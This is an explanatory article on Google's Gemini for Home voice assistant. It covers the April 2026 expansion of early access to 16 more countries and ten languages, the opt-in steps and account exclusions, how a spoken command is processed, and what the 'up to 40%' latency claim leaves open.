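# Gemini for Home and its April 2026 expansion to 16 more countries

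## Google Assistant, Gemini for Home and early access

Gemini for Home is Google's replacement for Google Assistant, the voice assistant on its smart speakers and displays. On 7 April 2026, Google expanded early access, an opt-in programme that runs ahead of general release, to 16 more countries and seven more languages, according to its Google Home release notes (Google, 2026). Two weeks later, it added Continued Conversation, which lets people ask a follow-up question without repeating "Hey Google". In November, Google announced that Google Assistant will stop working on home devices on 2 August 2027 (Schenck, 2026, *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*).

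### Smart speakers and the old assistant

A smart speaker is an internet-connected loudspeaker with microphones. People ask it to play music, set a kitchen timer, give the weather or switch off a lamp, and it replies aloud or carries out the action. A smart display adds a screen. To control a lamp by voice, the owner needs a bulb, plug or switch with its own connection and has to link it to the speaker through a phone app. Google's devices use the Google Home app.

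People in a room mostly talk to each other, so a smart speaker needs a signal that someone is addressing it. That signal is the hotword, a fixed phrase that wakes the device. Google's hotwords are "Hey Google" and "OK Google", and users normally have to say one before every request, even when making several in a row.

Google Assistant handled voice requests on Google's speakers from 2016. Assistants of that generation sorted each request into a type their engineers had foreseen, such as setting a timer or playing a song, and then picked out details such as the timer's length or the song's name. They relied on wording close to what the engineers expected, so roundabout requests often failed, even if anyone in the room would have understood them. Google conceded in *Gemini for Home*, its launch post for the new assistant, that people had spent years addressing their homes in "rigid, specific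 commands".

Users also mostly had to make requests one at a time. To dim the lights and warm the room, they asked for the first, waited, said the hotword again and asked for the second. They could get around this by building a routine, a stored list of actions triggered by a single phrase such as "Good morning", or by using an earlier form of Continued Conversation, which was available only in US English. Neither helped with requests that required some reasoning. In Google's example of a shopping list, the cook looked up a recipe and decided what to buy before dictating "eggs, milk and noodles" to Assistant.

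### What a large language model changes

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Because that text contains many ways of saying the same thing, the models do not depend on a list of expected wordings and can often interpret sentences that no engineer foresaw.

One of Google's launch examples is a request to turn off all the lights except those in the office. With simple commands, users had to switch everything off and then switch the office back on, or go through the other rooms one by one. A language model interprets "except" together with the rest of the sentence, so the assistant can work out which lights to turn off. Google wrote that commands with exceptions had been a "huge user request". An earlier announcement, *Gemini for Home* (Kattukaran, 2025), gave almost the same example with a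 bedroom instead of the office, and another that combined dimming the lights and setting the temperature in one sentence.

The model also draws on general knowledge. Someone upstairs who is about to cook can ask for the lights by the stove, and the assistant should turn on the kitchen lights downstairs. Users can ask for an egg timer without knowing how long an egg takes, or for the song from the film in which oil workers fly into space to blow up an asteroid. They can also ask the assistant to add the ingredients for pad thai to the shopping list, and it may ask about portions and dietary restrictions before adding them.

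Gemini for Home can also carry the subject of one request over to the next. In Google's example, a user asks why a dishwasher isn't draining, checks the filter, and asks what to look at next without mentioning the dishwasher again. At launch, the second question had to begin with "Hey Google". Only Gemini Live, a paid mode for open-ended spoken conversation, let users continue without repeating the phrase. Continued Conversation later allowed something similar for ordinary requests.

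Google picked these examples to sell the product, and the one about the office lights is harder than it looks. The assistant has to interpret the sentence and also have a correct record of which devices are lights and which room each is in. Google wrote in October 2025 that the request "just works", but its release notes of 2 March 2026 still listed fixes to such records. According to the notes, "turn off the kitchen" would now affect only the lights there, and a request for one room would no longer include devices that the owner had never assigned to a room. A lamp named "Table Glow" would count as a light, because the assistant now used the manufacturer's data as well as the name.

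### Google's reasons for replacing Assistant

In its launch post, Google argued that Assistant had been "functional, not intuitive or natural" and that a language model could turn an exchange of commands into something closer to conversation. In a companion post, Google said it had adapted Gemini to the home, where people are moving about and getting things done, and where several people share the same device.

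In an interview for Android Authority's *How Google plans to fix its smart home mess with Gemini* (2025), Anish Kattukaran, the chief product officer for Google Home and Nest, admitted that Google Home and Assistant had performed poorly. He said the company could either keep applying "band-aid" fixes to decade-old technology or build on Gemini. The fixes would have satisfied many existing users, but he thought they would only have prolonged the smart home's stagnation. Google also did not want to make people buy new hardware, so it set out to bring Gemini to every speaker, display, camera and doorbell it had made in the previous ten years. Kattukaran said that moving the older devices meant rewriting millions of lines of code.

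Assistant's old design helps explain why commands were rigid, but it does not by itself explain why commands that worked the year before began to fail. Android Authority described a significant decline in the reliability of Google's speakers, with months of glitches and bugs, and said some owners had given up on the system after spending hundreds or thousands of dollars on it. Six months later, 9to5Google's *Google Home expands Gemini access globally as the Assistant replacement improves* still treated "falling apart" as an understatement of Assistant's condition. This decline suggests poor upkeep, which a new model will fix only if Google also maintains the software around it. Kattukaran seems to have accepted this, since he promised more frequent updates and said Google would have to earn back trust over time.

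Google also had a commercial interest, which it did not list among its reasons. The basic assistant is free, but at launch Gemini Live and the more advanced camera features required Google Home Premium, a subscription that starts at $10 a month.

### From the announcement to the Mexican launch

In a post on 20 August 2025, Kattukaran announced that Gemini for Home would replace Assistant on existing speakers and displays "over time", in free and paid versions, with early access beginning in October. Google launched it on 1 October 2025, together with a redesigned Google Home app.

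Google launched several features that day, which rolled out at different speeds. Besides the voice assistant, they included written descriptions of camera recordings and Ask Home, which answers typed questions and controls devices inside the app. 9to5Google's *Google does Gemini for Home Q&A*, which collected answers Google gave the same week, said the early access sign-up would appear first in six English-speaking countries and from the following week in 14 others. Signing up only put a home on a waiting list. Access to the voice assistant began in the United States on 28 October, with other countries to follow in early 2026.

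Google kept to that date. *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* (Alexander, 2025) announced the start of the US rollout, in English only, on 28 October. Progress was slow at first. Two weeks in, Google's product lead for the assistant wrote on the company's community forum that people most often asked when they would get it, and that all US users would get it before any other market. The product lead also addressed confusion among people who manage more than one house, explaining that Google was inviting individual homes, so upgrading one house left the speakers in the others on Assistant, even under the same account. Google sent a second wave of invitations on 5 December, still only to US homes, according to Android Authority's *Waiting for Gemini in Google Home?* (2025).

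Google next extended early access to "all of Canada" and added Canadian French, according to its notes for 17 March 2026. The wording implies that some Canadian homes already had the assistant. Google also said that common commands such as "Turn on the lights" would run with up to 40% less latency, the time between the end of a spoken request and the device's action or reply.

The Mexican launch can be dated to 31 March 2026, although a later copy of Google's release notes is missing the line about it. The entry for that day still has the heading "Languages & Family", but the text below it covers lighting, appliances and news. Droid Life reproduced the entry with the missing text, which included a greeting to users in Mexico and listed Spanish as a new language in every supported country. The date comes from Thurrott (2026), whose report of the launch embeds a 31 March post by Kattukaran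 about another item in the same release and describes the accompanying updates as rolling out that day. This is consistent with Google's count on 27 May of 19 countries with the voice assistant, which matches the 16 added in April plus the United States, Canada and Mexico.

On 17 March, Google extended Ask Home and the camera features to 14 more countries, including Mexico and Germany, which is why its notes also list that earlier date next to Mexico. The new assistant reached speakers in Mexico two weeks later and speakers in Germany in June.

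### What early access means

In October 2025, Google defined early access as a chance to be among the first to try Gemini for Home and to give feedback while the company improves it. The programme is separate from Public Preview, an older, broader scheme for testing new Google Home app features. Users ask to join or receive an invitation, then choose whether to switch their home to Gemini.

Unlike most test programmes, early access does not let participants leave. A home that has moved to the new assistant cannot go back to the old one, according to Google's help page *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. The switch also affects everyone in the household, on every compatible speaker and display in the home, even if only one person decided to try the unfinished software.

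In an email to customers on 11 June 2026, which Li (2026) published at 9to5Google, Kattukaran wrote that over 3.5 million users had opted in to early access since October. This is the figure behind the "millions" of users. It counts people who agreed to take part, so it doesn't measure daily use. It may also understate how many people live with the assistant, since one person's opt-in covers the whole household.

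Google has given no explicit reason for keeping the label at that scale, but its statements about the programme suggest two. The first is to get feedback. In the launch post, Google invited people to try the features "as we work to perfect the experience", and Alexander told US users that they were a crucial part of building the assistant. Google's *Try the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* (2026) repeated that sentence word for word to Australians on 10 April. In his email, Kattukaran called the programme a "direct line to our engineering team", credited user feedback with more than 2,500 bug fixes, and counted over 50 major feature updates, with a release every other week. These are Google's own totals, and the large number of fixes reflects how much needed fixing as well as how hard the team worked.

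The other likely reason is capacity, because an invitation programme lets a company add homes only as fast as it can serve them. In early May 2026 Google had increased its capacity and was clearing the queue every day, according to Android Authority's *Gemini for Home expansion accelerates as Google clears waitlists daily* (2026). On 27 May it let all existing users in the 19 countries opt in, except those in homes with Google Workspace accounts or child accounts under Family Link, Google's parental control service.

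After that, capacity explains much less, because most homes in those countries no longer had to wait for an invitation. The label stayed, however. Android Authority (2026) reported an update on 5 August that still carried it, and that month Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features* listed the voice assistant as early access in all 20 countries where it was available, including the United States. By then the label served mainly as a notice that Google did not consider the assistant finished. People who bought the Google Home Speaker, Google's 2026 model, also had to opt in to early access to use Gemini on it.

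## The April 2026 expansion: countries, languages and how homes got in

By the end of March 2026, Google had brought the voice assistant to the United States, Canada and Mexico. On 7 April, Google added 16 countries. Thirteen are in Europe: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The other three are Australia, Japan and New Zealand. In the announcement, Google also repeated its March claim that common commands ran up to 40% faster.

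Google had named all 16 countries in October 2025, in answers collected by 9to5Google. They were on a list of 20 countries where people could sign up for early access or soon would be able to, along with the United States, Canada, Mexico and Germany. Someone in London or Sydney could therefore have spent about six months on the waiting list before the assistant reached their country. A commenter on 9to5Google's report of the April expansion had signed up "ages ago" and already had the assistant, with its new Australian voices. India and some other important markets were still missing, according to Android Central's *Gemini for Home is finally expanding to more countries*.

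### Seven new languages, ten in all

Google announced seven new languages, but under the heading "New languages" it named nine: Danish, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Norwegian and Swedish. English and French account for the difference, because the assistant had worked in English since the US launch and Google had added Canadian French on 17 March. Google may have listed them again because people in the new countries could use them for the first time.

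Spain was one of the new countries, but Spanish is not among the nine languages because Google had already added it for every supported country a week earlier, with the Mexican launch. Including Spanish makes ten languages in all. Some news reports combined the two counts. For instance, Thurrott's *Google Gemini for Home Early Access Expands to 16 New Countries* reported seven new languages but then listed all ten as new.

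Finland was one of the 16 countries, but Finnish is not one of the ten languages, so Finnish households had to speak to the assistant in another language. On 17 March Google included Finnish among 30 languages that Gemini Live, the paid conversation mode, could translate between. Google did not say in its notes why it offered Finnish for translation but not for household commands.

Google warns people who are having trouble getting access that a language on the list may still be unavailable in their country. The speed upgrades it released on 28 April covered only English, French and Spanish, so speakers of the seven languages added that month had to wait.

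### From request to switch

Google admits whole homes, but one person has to make the request. Google's April announcement and its help page together give the following steps:

1. The user updates the Google Home app. For the April countries, Google required version 4.12 or newer, the same version it had asked Canadians to install three weeks before.
2. In Google Groups, Google's service for mailing lists and discussion groups, the user checks that the setting "Add me to their groups" is on. Google doesn't explain this step. It probably keeps early access members in a group and cannot add an account that blocks such additions.
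3. Back in the Home app, the user taps the profile picture, then Home settings, then Early Access, and asks to join. Nothing in the home changes yet.
4. When the home's turn comes, Google sends a notification with the message "Introducing Gemini for Home". Anyone who closes it can start from a banner in Home settings instead.
5. The user taps "Get started", acknowledges Google's disclosures, sets up the voice assistant and chooses how strictly it should filter its answers.

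The last step applies to the whole household and cannot be undone. A device that is not yet compatible stays on Assistant and switches to Gemini automatically if Google later adds support for it.

The names of Google's test programmes made it easy to join the wrong one. Besides early access and Public Preview, Google's help page in May listed a Preview Program for the software inside speakers and displays. The page accurately described the early access sign-up as a way to "express interest", since the request only put the home in a queue.

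People can check whether their home has switched by looking at the names of the available voices. Assistant's voices are named after colours, such as Red, and Gemini's can be named after plants, such as Pothos. People can also ask the assistant what it is. Google says Gemini should answer that it is a "language learning model", apparently a slip for "large language model".

### Accounts that kept a home out

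Google Workspace accounts, which are mainly for businesses and other organisations, and child accounts under Family Link were not eligible. As Google worded the restriction on 27 May, a home with either type of account could not opt in. An adult with an ordinary Gmail account could therefore be unable to opt in because a partner had joined the home with a work address or a child in the family had a Family Link account.

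Some families use Workspace to run email on their own domain. On the day of the April expansion, Google began letting them use the Home app to invite people with addresses on other domains, move their old Nest accounts across and set up the newest Nest thermostats, doorbells and cameras. They still could not use the new voice assistant, and in August Google was still telling users that it required a personal account.

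The exclusion of child accounts was harder to foresee, because Google had advertised support for children with supervised accounts in its April announcement.

### A one-week rollout and a 50-day wait

On 7 April Google said that within a week the rollout would reach every eligible user who opted in, which would mean by about 14 April. Kattukaran, the product chief, gave the same timetable, and Thurrott and Android Central reported it.

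Google's Australian team was more cautious, saying in a post on 10 April that early access was starting in Australia that day and that the assistant would reach all existing users "over the coming months". The two statements can both be correct, since the first covered people who asked for access and the second covered everyone with a Google speaker or display. But the Australian timetable proved the better guide to when ordinary owners could expect the assistant.

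Google was still expanding access on the first weekend of May. Schoon reported in *Google Home will roll out Gemini upgrades more widely in Europe, Asia-Pacific* that Kattukaran said "significant" expansions had taken place over the previous two weeks and would continue into the next. Those two weeks began after the promised week had ended. Android Authority noted that Google's phased rollouts are often slower than users would like, and that this one was too.

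Kattukaran also said that Google was clearing the queue "every day" and that opting in "bumps you to the top of the list". If so, the list must also have included homes that had not opted in. It is unclear how long people waited, because clearing the queue every day could mean emptying it or only admitting another batch, and he gave no figures for its length.

On 27 May, 50 days after the rollout began, Google announced that all existing users in the 19 countries could now opt in, except those in homes with the excluded accounts. Some homes already had the assistant in April. The announcement removed a limit on who could join but did not move anyone to Gemini automatically. It also suggests that Google missed its target, because Google would have had little reason to say that all existing users could "now" opt in if every eligible person had been able to do so since the middle of April. The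 queue in early May is weaker evidence, since new people could have joined it after the first week.

The announcement covered only existing users. By August, according to Google, new customers could make their home eligible by adding a Google Home Speaker.

### Germany's later start

Germany became the 20th country to get Gemini for Home on 2 June, eight weeks after the April group. Google said that users there would start receiving invitations, with a banner in the app's settings. Six days earlier, it had opened early access to existing users in all the other countries.

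Google gave no reason for the delay in Germany. Language does not explain it well, because the assistant had worked in German since 7 April, when it launched in Austria and Switzerland. European Union law cannot be the whole explanation, because ten of the April countries are also members. Google had not overlooked Germany either, since the country was on the October sign-up list.

Capacity is a more plausible explanation. Germany has more people than any of the April countries except Japan, and Google added Germany just after making room for all existing users in the other 19 countries. This is only a guess from the timing, and a legal or commercial problem specific to Germany would fit the same dates.

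### The app features' separate timetable

German households could already use other parts of Gemini for Home by then, because Germany was among the 14 countries where Google released Ask Home and the camera features on 17 March. That release also included Help me create, which turns a typed description into an automation, such as switching on a lamp when a door opens, and Home Brief, a daily summary of camera events.

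Six countries already had the features, so the total was 20. The same 20 countries would have the voice assistant by June, so the two rollouts are easy to confuse.

| Countries | App and camera features | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Before 17 March 2026 | From 28 October 2025 |
| Canada | Before 17 March 2026 | All of Canada from 17 March 2026 |
| Australia, Ireland, New Zealand, United Kingdom | Before 17 March 2026 | From 7 April 2026 |
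| Mexico | From 17 March 2026 | From 31 March 2026 |
| Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland | From 17 March 2026 | From 7 April 2026 |
| Germany | From 17 March 2026 | From 2 June 2026 |

The dates mark the start of early access in each country, so many homes got the features later. For example, in May Google's help page listed Germany for Ask Home but not for the voice assistant.

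Google offered the app features in countries where it sold Google Home Premium, and households could use them without switching their speakers to Gemini. Basic use of Ask Home is free, Help me create comes with either paid plan, and the camera features need the more expensive Advanced plan.

Features that needed both the voice assistant and the cameras took longer to become available outside the United States. A subscriber in Paris could have had Home Brief in the app from March and the voice assistant on a speaker from April, but could not yet ask the speaker for the summary or about a camera's live view, such as whether the rubbish bins were out. On 2 June Google extended both features to Advanced plan subscribers in all supported countries and languages.

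### From June to December 2026

In August, Google's help page listed the same 20 countries and ten languages, still without India or Finnish. The expansion had added the remaining countries that Google named in October 2025, and no others.

There is no sign that Google had added a 21st country by early December. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) described Google's second update of November, which brought faster commands, bug fixes and more expressive storytelling, but mentioned no new countries or languages. The update was still for "Early Access users". On 3 December, 13 months after the US rollout began, *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* (Grush, 2026) also described the assistant as in early access.

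Households outside the 20 countries also face the retirement of Assistant in August 2027. According to Schenck, Google has said that Gemini will be available "across all devices", which is a promise about hardware. Google has yet to say which further countries and languages it will add before Assistant stops working.

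## How Gemini for Home carries out a spoken command

When someone says "Hey Google, turn on the kitchen lights", the assistant has to detect the hotword, work out when the person has finished talking, transcribe the speech, interpret the request, choose the right devices, send them a command and reply. Most voice assistants go through these steps, although some of the steps overlap. For instance, software can start transcribing while the person is still talking.

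Google has described parts of this process for Gemini for Home, mostly in short release notes about problems it had fixed. It warns that it produces the notes with Gemini's help and may need to correct them. For the parts Google hasn't described, the best guide is how such systems usually work.

### Detecting the hotword

An idle speaker checks a few seconds of sound at a time for "Hey Google", according to Google's *Data security and privacy on devices that work with Assistant*. It sends audio to Google's servers only if it detects the phrase. The recording may include a few seconds from before the phrase so that it captures the whole request, according to Google's safety site.

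Google wrote both descriptions about Assistant, but Gemini for Home listens for the same phrase on many of the same speakers, so this step has probably changed little.

Hotword detectors are usually small programs that only have to recognise one or two phrases, so a cheap chip can run one all day. They sometimes wake the device when nobody has called it, and a stricter detector does this less often but misses more real requests. Google lets owners adjust the sensitivity in the Home app, and in late June it improved the filtering of accidental triggers, according to release notes reproduced by Droid Life. Assistant devices do not send Google any recordings of sounds that nearly triggered them, according to Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve*.

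### Detecting the end of the request

The system has to infer when a person has finished a request. The simplest method is to wait for a set length of silence. If the wait is too short, the assistant cuts people off when they pause, but a long wait adds latency that makes every request feel slow.

A silence limit that suits someone who talks quickly may cut off someone who talks slowly. Suppose an assistant stops listening after 0.7 seconds of silence (the figures here are invented). A fast talker may never pause that long mid-sentence, and would get a quicker reply if the limit were 0.4 seconds. A slow talker might pause for 0.9 seconds between "set a timer for" and "twelve minutes", so the assistant would hear only half the sentence.

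Early users of Gemini for Home complained that it cut them off, according to Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements*. Google said on 2 March that it had made this less common, and on 13 April that the system now considered how fast a person was talking. Google did not explain the method, but the assistant probably allows slow talkers a longer pause before it stops listening.

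Android Authority's *Gemini in Google Home is getting a whole lot better* (2026) described this as Gemini starting to recognise a user's speech patterns. Google's description is narrower. The system could measure a person's speaking pace separately for each request without remembering anything about them.

Fast talkers also pause, for example to remember the name of a playlist, so many systems check whether the words so far make a complete request as well as measuring pace. "Set a timer for" is clearly incomplete. It is harder to tell whether the user has finished when the words before the pause already make a complete request, as in two of Google's examples. In the notes of 28 April, the user sets a ten-minute timer, pauses, and adds "and turn off the fan". *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* (Chen and Alexander, 2026) shows that people can correct themselves with the example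 "Turn off the coffee maker…I meant turn it on!" If the system stops listening at the pause, it turns off the coffee maker and the language model never receives the correction.

### Turning sound into words

Speech recognition software usually converts the recording into text, using both the sounds and the likelihood of different word sequences. Assistant worked with text at least some of the time, since Google says it transcribes requests for certain outside services and sends them the text without the audio. Some newer models, including Gemini models, can also process audio directly. It is unclear which method Google's speakers use.

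Other people's voices make this step harder. On 30 September, Google improved how Gemini filters out background conversation so that it would ignore fewer real commands. Kellen (2026) copied Google's notes on the update in *Google Home Gets 20+ Improvements in Big Update* before Google temporarily took them down, and Oberoi (2026) reported the same changes later that day in *Gemini for Home is now better at hearing you in noisy rooms*.

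The same update improved recognition in households where people commonly speak three languages. Playlist names are also difficult to recognize because people can choose any name they like. Google says that since April, Gemini has been better at finding a playlist when the user gets the name slightly wrong or the room is noisy.

Google's 2026 speaker has three microphones designed to pick up voices from across a room, according to Pickr's *Google Home Speaker reviewed*. Chen and Alexander wrote that its microphone processing adapts to the surroundings.

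### Interpreting the request

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to start a timer. Developers usually give the model a list of available actions and the details each one needs. The model writes its choice in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out. For "set a pizza timer for 12 minutes", the model would write the action, the length and the label "pizza". Google probably uses a similar method for Gemini for Home.

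The model helps most when a request depends on meaning. If someone says "Pause all my bread timers", Gemini should pause every timer connected with baking bread, according to Google's notes of 27 May. Software that only compared words might miss one labelled "dough". Some questions need several lookups in a row. To give the weather for a team's next baseball game, the assistant has to look up the game's time and place, then the forecast.

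The assistant also needs information that the user leaves out. Since 2 March it has used the home address from the Google Home app for weather and local news. It has to keep track of recent requests too, so that someone who asks how much time is left on a timer can ask "how about now?" a few minutes later. In November, according to Keverenge, Google fixed a bug that sometimes made Gemini lose this context, for example when a user turned off the living room lights and soon afterwards asked for them back on.

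Even a one-word request like "stop" can be ambiguous, since it can refer to an alarm, a timer, the music, the assistant's reply or the whole conversation. On 27 May Google made it possible to silence a reply with "stop" without also stopping the music behind it. *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that in October Google had to fix the opposite mistake, in which Gemini took "stop" to mean the end of the conversation and left an alarm, timer or song running.

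A language model can also write a plausible sentence that is false. In its May notes, Google reported fewer cases in which Gemini wrongly told users it could not play music or control lights. In April, it fixed a similar problem in which Gemini told users that their lists did not exist. An older assistant could also fail to understand a request, but a fluent false denial is more misleading because it gives the user a reason to stop trying.

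Google seems to handle some requests differently from others. In April it gave Gemini "more thinking capabilities" for notes and lists, and sped up answers to simple questions about the date and time. Extra reasoning helps with removing all the vegetables from a shopping list, but would only delay an answer to "What time is it?"

An owner can also type a custom command into a routine. Since the 30 September update, Gemini has interpreted these commands as if someone had spoken them to the device. Google presented the change as a way to make routines more predictable, which suggests that typed and spoken versions of the same command could previously have different results.

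### Choosing the device

The assistant relies on its record of the home to act on "turn off all the lights". This record includes each device's name, type and room, and Google's fixes of 2 March show how the assistant uses these details.

Some people manage several homes from one account. Google limited "turn off all lights" and "turn on all the lights" to the current home, presumably the one where the person is speaking. Without that limit, someone going to bed in their flat could also turn off the lights in a holiday cottage where guests are staying.

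Google decided that "Turn off the kitchen" should affect only lights. Taken literally, the command covers everything connected in the room, perhaps including a coffee machine or the plug that powers a freezer. Anyone who wants the coffee machine off has to ask for that specifically. Most people probably mean just the lights, and leaving a coffee machine on is usually a smaller mistake than switching off a freezer.

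The manufacturer's data can identify "Table Glow" as a lamp only if that data matches how the owner uses the device. A smart plug's manufacturer will normally describe it as a plug, even if the owner bought it to control a lamp.

With these fixes, the assistant can handle "turn off the kitchen" by turning off only the lights assigned to the kitchen in the current home. That includes Table Glow if it is in the kitchen.

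Four weeks later, Google said it had made Gemini much better at distinguishing between a "lamp" and a "light". In a bedroom with a "bedside lamp" and a "ceiling light", the user may choose one of these words to pick out a particular device. A language model can miss this because it is good at recognising that the two words often mean the same thing in conversation. A simple comparison of names would avoid the mistake.

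Some requests don't make the type of device clear either. One of Google's examples in May was "Make the living room a little warmer". That usually means the heating, but people also call yellowish light warm. In a room with both a thermostat and colour-changing bulbs, the assistant has to judge which one the person means.

### Sending the command and replying

Other companies make many of the devices that Google's assistant controls. These devices connect in two main ways, according to Google's October 2025 post for developers. In a cloud-to-cloud connection, Google's servers send the command to the manufacturer's servers, which pass it to the device. With Matter, a standard shared by many manufacturers, commands can travel over the home network.

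A lamp with a cloud-to-cloud connection can fail to respond even when Gemini interprets the request correctly and chooses the right device. The manufacturer's servers may have a fault, or the link between the owner's Google and manufacturer accounts may have expired. Google told developers that a home with Gemini is "only as good as the quality of its device integrations" and urged them to test theirs. In April 2026 it gave manufacturers a page for monitoring connection errors and began prompting owners in the Home app to renew expired links.

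Local connections avoid some of these problems. In October, Google began letting people control Philips Hue lights locally through a Google Home hub, using Matter and their existing Hue bridge, the box that connects the lights to the home network. Oberoi reported that other Matter devices with a compatible hub should also respond faster.

The assistant then confirms what it has done. In March, Google shortened many of these replies, so Gemini would say "Alarm set for 9 AM" without first saying it had created an alarm. The new speaker also has a ring of light that shows when it is listening, thinking or responding.

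Gemini for Home can carry out a command correctly but describe it incorrectly in its spoken confirmation. A bug made the Nest Hub, one of Google's smart displays, confirm some evening alarms as morning ones, although the alarms still appeared to be set correctly, according to Android Authority's *Gemini for Home just got better at handling your most complex requests* (2026). On 5 May, Google announced a fix for AM/PM mix-ups.

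### Three actions in one sentence

In one of Google's examples from 27 May, a cook uses a single sentence to request a 20-minute timer for the chicken, a run of the vacuum cleaner and relaxing music.

After detecting the hotword, the system has to keep listening through two likely pauses, one after "chicken" and one after "cleaner". If it stopped at the first, it would capture only the timer request. The language model then has to divide the full command into three actions. It can't split the sentence at every "and", because a request for Simon and Garfunkel has only one action. It also has to recognise that "chicken" is a label for the timer, not a request for a recipe.

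The timer needs no other device. For the vacuum cleaner, the assistant has to find it in the record of the home. If there is one upstairs and another downstairs, the assistant has to choose one or ask which the user means. It can then send the command through the manufacturer's servers or Matter. For the music, it has to pick a streaming service and something suitable to play.

Until an October update, Gemini could respond to a request for "relaxing music" with background sounds such as rain or white noise, according to Oberoi. The words were clear, but Gemini matched them to the wrong kind of audio. It now plays music from the user's streaming service.

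It is also unclear how well Gemini could combine music with household commands at that time. *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that it could not do so until an update on 2 September. Yet Google had advertised such a combination in May, and Chen and Alexander gave an example in June with dimmed lights, relaxing music and a timer. The commands in the September report stop or skip music that is already playing, whereas those in Google's earlier examples start it. Perhaps Gemini could already start music as part of a combined request but could not yet control music that was playing. The earlier combinations may also have worked only some of the time.

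Google introduced these compound commands in stages. In March, users could cancel one timer and set another in a single request. In early May, they could add ingredients to a shopping list while checking spices off a pantry list. By the end of that month, Google's examples included lowering the blinds, dimming the lights, setting a timer and starting a podcast with one command.

Each added action is also one more thing that can fail. If the timer starts but the vacuum cleaner is offline, a simple "OK" would mislead the cook, so the reply has to cover each action separately.

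### Which Gemini model it uses

On 2 March, Google switched the assistant to "more recent Gemini Models" for answering factual questions, but did not name them. On 5 May, it upgraded Gemini for Home to Gemini 3.1, which it called "our most advanced model yet". Google said the upgrade had already reached all early access users.

Google said the new model was better at requests with several steps and at telling similarly named lists apart, so that it didn't create duplicates. It also announced better handling of recurring and all-day events. Users could move a workout back an hour or ask when their yoga class was. Google grouped these changes under the model upgrade, but some may have come from other software. The confusion between AM and PM, for example, could have been a bug in how the assistant worded its replies.

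The version number alone doesn't identify which model the speakers run, because companies often offer a model in several sizes. At the time, Gemini 3.1 was available as the "Pro" model in Google's Gemini app and also powered Gemini Live, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini for Home voice assistant gets Gemini 3.1 upgrade* (2026). Google did not specify in its notes whether the home assistant used the same model as the app.

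Google mentioned more model updates on 27 May and 8 June, again without version numbers. Keverenge, reporting on the late November update, did not name a new model for the assistant either. Gemini 3.1 is therefore the latest version Google is known to have named for the assistant, but Google may have changed the model since.

### What runs on the speaker and what runs on Google's servers

Google's documentation for Assistant is clear only about the start of the process. Gemini for Home probably works as follows.

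| Step | Where it runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hotword detection | On the speaker or display | Google's description of Assistant |
| End-of-speech detection | Unknown | Voice assistants can do this in either place |
| Speech recognition | Probably Google's servers | Assistant devices send recordings there |
| Interpretation and choice of device | Probably Google's servers | Google's notes and the speakers' limited hardware |
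| Command to the device | Through the manufacturer's servers or locally through Matter | Google's post for developers and the October update |
| Spoken reply | Probably created on Google's servers and played by the speaker | Common practice |

The speakers' hardware is strong evidence that the main language model runs elsewhere. Google's 2026 speaker has a small four-core chip and one gigabyte of memory, according to Pickr. That is enough for a hotword detector but far too little for a large language model. Google has also brought Gemini to its original 2016 speaker, according to Android Central's *I upgraded to the new Google Home Speaker for the AI*. On 11 May, Google attributed faster control of lights to improved "backend processing", which normally means work on a company's servers.

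Android Central's reviewer reached a similar conclusion after waiting five to ten seconds for the new speaker to add bananas to a grocery list. The delay is weaker evidence, since a fault on the speaker could also have caused it.

With local Matter control, only the sending of the command to the device happens within the home. If Google's servers still interpret the spoken request, a locally connected Hue light will not respond to a voice command when the home's internet is down.

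## Response times and the "up to 40%" claim

Slow replies were a persistent complaint during the first months of Gemini for Home, according to CE Pro's *Google Gemini Update Highlights the Challenges LLMs Can Face in Smart Homes* (2026), an article for professional installers. On X, one user described waiting 10 to 15 seconds for Gemini to turn off the lights, and another said the delays made it feel like a "gimmick". Google responded in 2026 with a long series of speed updates for voice commands. It is known to have given figures for only two of them, the "up to 40%" claim in March and a saving of up to 1.5 seconds in April.

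### Where the 40% figure came from

Google published the figure in its release notes of 17 March 2026, three weeks before the assistant reached the 16 new countries. It wrote that everyday commands such as "Turn on the lights" should have "latency improvements up to 40%".

Kattukaran, the product chief, put the cut at roughly 30% to 40% for the most common voice requests in a post on X, according to Android Central's *Hop to it*. He also said that error rates had fallen significantly and that the rollout was complete. The undated article places Google's 2 March update in the previous week, so he may have posted before the release notes came out.

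The release notes for 7 April do not contain the "up to 40%" figure. Google repeated it that day in a separate announcement, which jetstream.blog's *Gemini for Home Latest Update* (2026) summarised. Much of that announcement covered features Google had already released in March, such as lighting "the color of the ocean" and shorter replies. Google was evidently introducing the assistant to new countries, and there is no sign that it had cut response times by another 40%.

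The figure was also of little use to people in those countries. Google appears to have compared the new version of Gemini for Home with an earlier one, which they had never used. They were switching from Google Assistant, and Google did not say whether Gemini for Home was faster than Google Assistant.

### What "up to" leaves open

"Up to 40%" describes only the largest improvement. If one command became 40% faster and all the others 5% faster, the claim would still be true. Kattukaran's range is more informative because it has a lower end, but he did not explain whether it covered different commands, devices or homes.

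Google did not say how long these commands took before the update, and it gave no average or test method. It is also unclear whether Google stopped the clock when its servers sent the command or when the lamp came on. A slow connection to the lamp would affect only the second measurement.

Google does not seem to have published these details since. They do not appear in its release notes up to 8 June, in Chen and Alexander's launch post for the new speaker, or in news reports on the updates from September to November.

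An average would help, but it could hide the delays that annoy people most. Suppose someone gives ten commands, of which nine take one second each and one takes ten seconds. The average is 1.9 seconds. If an update cuts the nine quick commands by 40% but doesn't speed up the slow one, the average falls to 1.54 seconds, but the slow command still takes ten. Engineers therefore often report the slowest few per cent of cases separately.

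### The arithmetic

A 40% cut leaves 60% of the original wait. Two seconds become 1.2, and four seconds become 2.4.

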